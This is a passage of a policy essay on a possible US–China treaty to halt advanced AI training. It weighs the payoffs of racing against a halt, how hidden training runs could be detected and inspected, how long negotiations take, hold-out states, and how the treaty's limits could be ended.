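A treaty needs a deal that the United States and China both prefer to racing, and Trump's remarks suggest that he does not see one. Suppose that an American president values winning the race at +10, losing it at −5 and a verified halt at +2, and thinks the United States has a 70% chance of winning. If the technology were safe, racing would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so the president would refuse the halt. Now add a chance q that the winner loses control of its system, at a cost of −100. The value of racing becomes

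> (1 − q) × 5.5 − 100q

and it drops below 2 once q is more than about 3.3%. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%, and at that level racing is worth about −5. These values are made up, and the answer depends on them. A president who rated a catastrophe at only −20 would go on racing until q reached about 14%.

With the same values and a 30% chance of winning, China would prefer a halt even if the technology were completely safe. Its interest in an agreement is therefore weak evidence that it fears the technology. Trump has made a similar point, saying, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". The size of the lead also matters. Trump put it at a year or more, while Finke uses an estimate of about seven months. If the president thought the odds were even, racing would be worth only 2.5 with no risk, so a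 fairly small risk would make a halt more attractive.

Amodei replies that a country would lose relatively little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That may be true of a speed limit, but MIRI's draft would require much more. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would have to give up its lead and that the political will for this does not yet exist. They expect it to emerge suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. The chemical weapons talks loosely fit that pattern because the American position changed after years of stalemate, and a draft was available when it did.

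### Hidden training runs

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if the two sides shared warning signs and had enforceable brakes. Such a pact would depend on whether they could detect cheating.

Mint argues that a limit well above today's best models could be enforced, because anyone breaking it would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and would have to convince everyone that the chips were doing something else. A limit far below today's best models is harder to enforce. If each H100 manages about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 needs roughly four years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft bans training. About 130 chips would reach it in six months and, at MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, would cost around $4 million. A low limit is safer if states obey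 it, but a cheat can break it with far less equipment. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research on training across many scattered sites, since such training would let someone link small clusters that inspectors never visit.

Chips resemble chemical plants for inspection purposes, because they come from few suppliers and are hard to hide in large numbers. Research on algorithms is closer to biology, because a few people can do it on ordinary computers, and an inspector who saw their code might learn a company's secrets without finding any violation. By analogy with the chemical and biological weapons treaties, governments could probably agree to inspect data centres much sooner than laboratories. MIRI proposes policing research mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence services.

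MIRI's decision rule may also be a problem. Its Council must approve challenge inspections unanimously, so it appears that China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. A two-member council cannot use that rule, but the treaty could give each power a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not refuse.

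Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American protection of allies has done more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Four more countries have acquired them since the treaty. That could count as a success over more than fifty years, but an AI treaty would have to do better if a single superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

### Years of talks, months of progress

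The chemical weapons treaty took eight years from the first rolling text and another four to enter into force, while an AI model can be out of date in less than a year. Matthias Spielkamp, the director of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said of the leaders' declaration that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* ("Heads of state demand strict control of advanced AI") reports that he wants the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking. They could do that immediately and still negotiate, but domestic enforcement would not give either superpower any assurance about the other.

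Governments can conclude some treaties quickly. They signed the landmine treaty 14 months after Canada's invitation. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect a month later. Both treaties had a narrow aim, and the nuclear one followed a recent disaster. Governments could probably negotiate an agreement on reporting AI incidents about as quickly, but almost certainly not one limiting AI training. Trager notes that the Financial Action Task Force adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, which it could do because it already existed.

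The policy researcher David Manheim argues that governments can agree on shared goals before they agree on details. The ozone agreements support his argument, since the Montreal Protocol added limits two years after the Vienna Convention. But a vague goal can leave a dispute unresolved, as "full life cycle" did in the plastics talks. A goal such as "AI must remain under human control" could have the same problem, because almost nobody would oppose it and a company could claim to be meeting it already. "No training above a set scale until the parties agree that it is safe" would be more useful, even with the scale left blank, because governments would know what they still had to decide.

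States can also act before a treaty is in force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows them to apply a treaty provisionally. The United States and China could also freeze their largest training runs for a fixed period while they negotiate. Governments may hesitate to do this, because a freeze removes much of the pressure on the side that is behind to reach an agreement.

### Hold-outs and a deal between two powers

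Every added subject gives some party another reason to hold out. The illustrative package has five subjects, all directly about advanced AI. It leaves out copyright, jobs, online speech and autonomous weapons, which other negotiators are working on with a 2028 deadline. It also leaves out tariffs and the status of Taiwan, where the two powers have larger disputes that could prevent agreement on everything else. However, a state that cares little about AI may want something that such a narrow package cannot offer.

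Hold-outs matter more in an AI treaty than in most others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. They think the two powers could bring in nearly everyone with security promises, access to AI and, if necessary, sanctions. Selling chips only to members would put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage, as the closing move of the Uruguay Round did.

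MIRI's draft goes further and recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations, as a last resort, against facilities that are developing superintelligence. Many governments would probably refuse to sign a text that gave two great powers a legal argument for bombing a data centre on their soil. But the clause might deter cheating, so its supporters would want something in return for dropping it. One compromise is to send such cases to the UN Security Council, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto there.

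The remaining objection is that two countries have no right to decide for everyone. Scher and colleagues reply that the Council reflects where the power lies and that a small council can act quickly. This is a fair argument for letting it make an emergency decision on a threshold, but a weak one for letting it decide who shares in the benefits. The two kinds of decision could go to different bodies. The United States and China would each keep a veto over the limits, and all members would vote on access and capacity. The details would probably be contentious, since seats and voting rules on the seabed Council were among the last disputes at the Law of the Sea Conference. Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the other signatories of the September declaration asked governments to make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They did not say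 how their proposed institution should vote, but they might well want a second body in which all members have a vote.

### How the limits would end

Governments may be more willing to accept a limit if they know how it could be lifted. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only explain how a dissatisfied state can leave. His paper, written for a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, considers what conditions an AI agreement could use.

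A fixed date for ending the limits is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge safety, but governments might disagree with its verdict and would lose some control over their own policy. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence about more powerful systems, and anyone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident on purpose. Finke therefore recommends that the agreement create an organisation and give it five years to propose conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

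That default would favour any party that wanted the limits to end. If an extension needed everyone's consent, one government could refuse both the conditions and the extension, and the treaty would lapse. The WTO's fisheries agreement faces a similar deadline in 2029. The opposite default, under which limits stay until everyone agrees to lift them, gives the same power to the most cautious government, and the United States might never sign on those terms. Negotiators could compromise by letting the limit rise in small steps unless, for example, either superpower objected. A superpower that wanted to keep the limit where it was would then have to object openly at each step.

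The notice period for withdrawal raises a similar conflict. MIRI proposes 12 months, during which the other parties could ensure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Finke proposes four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. He is concerned that a country outside the treaty could suddenly catch up, in which case a year would be too long for members to wait. If the treaty included every state able to build such a data centre, he would omit the right to withdraw altogether.
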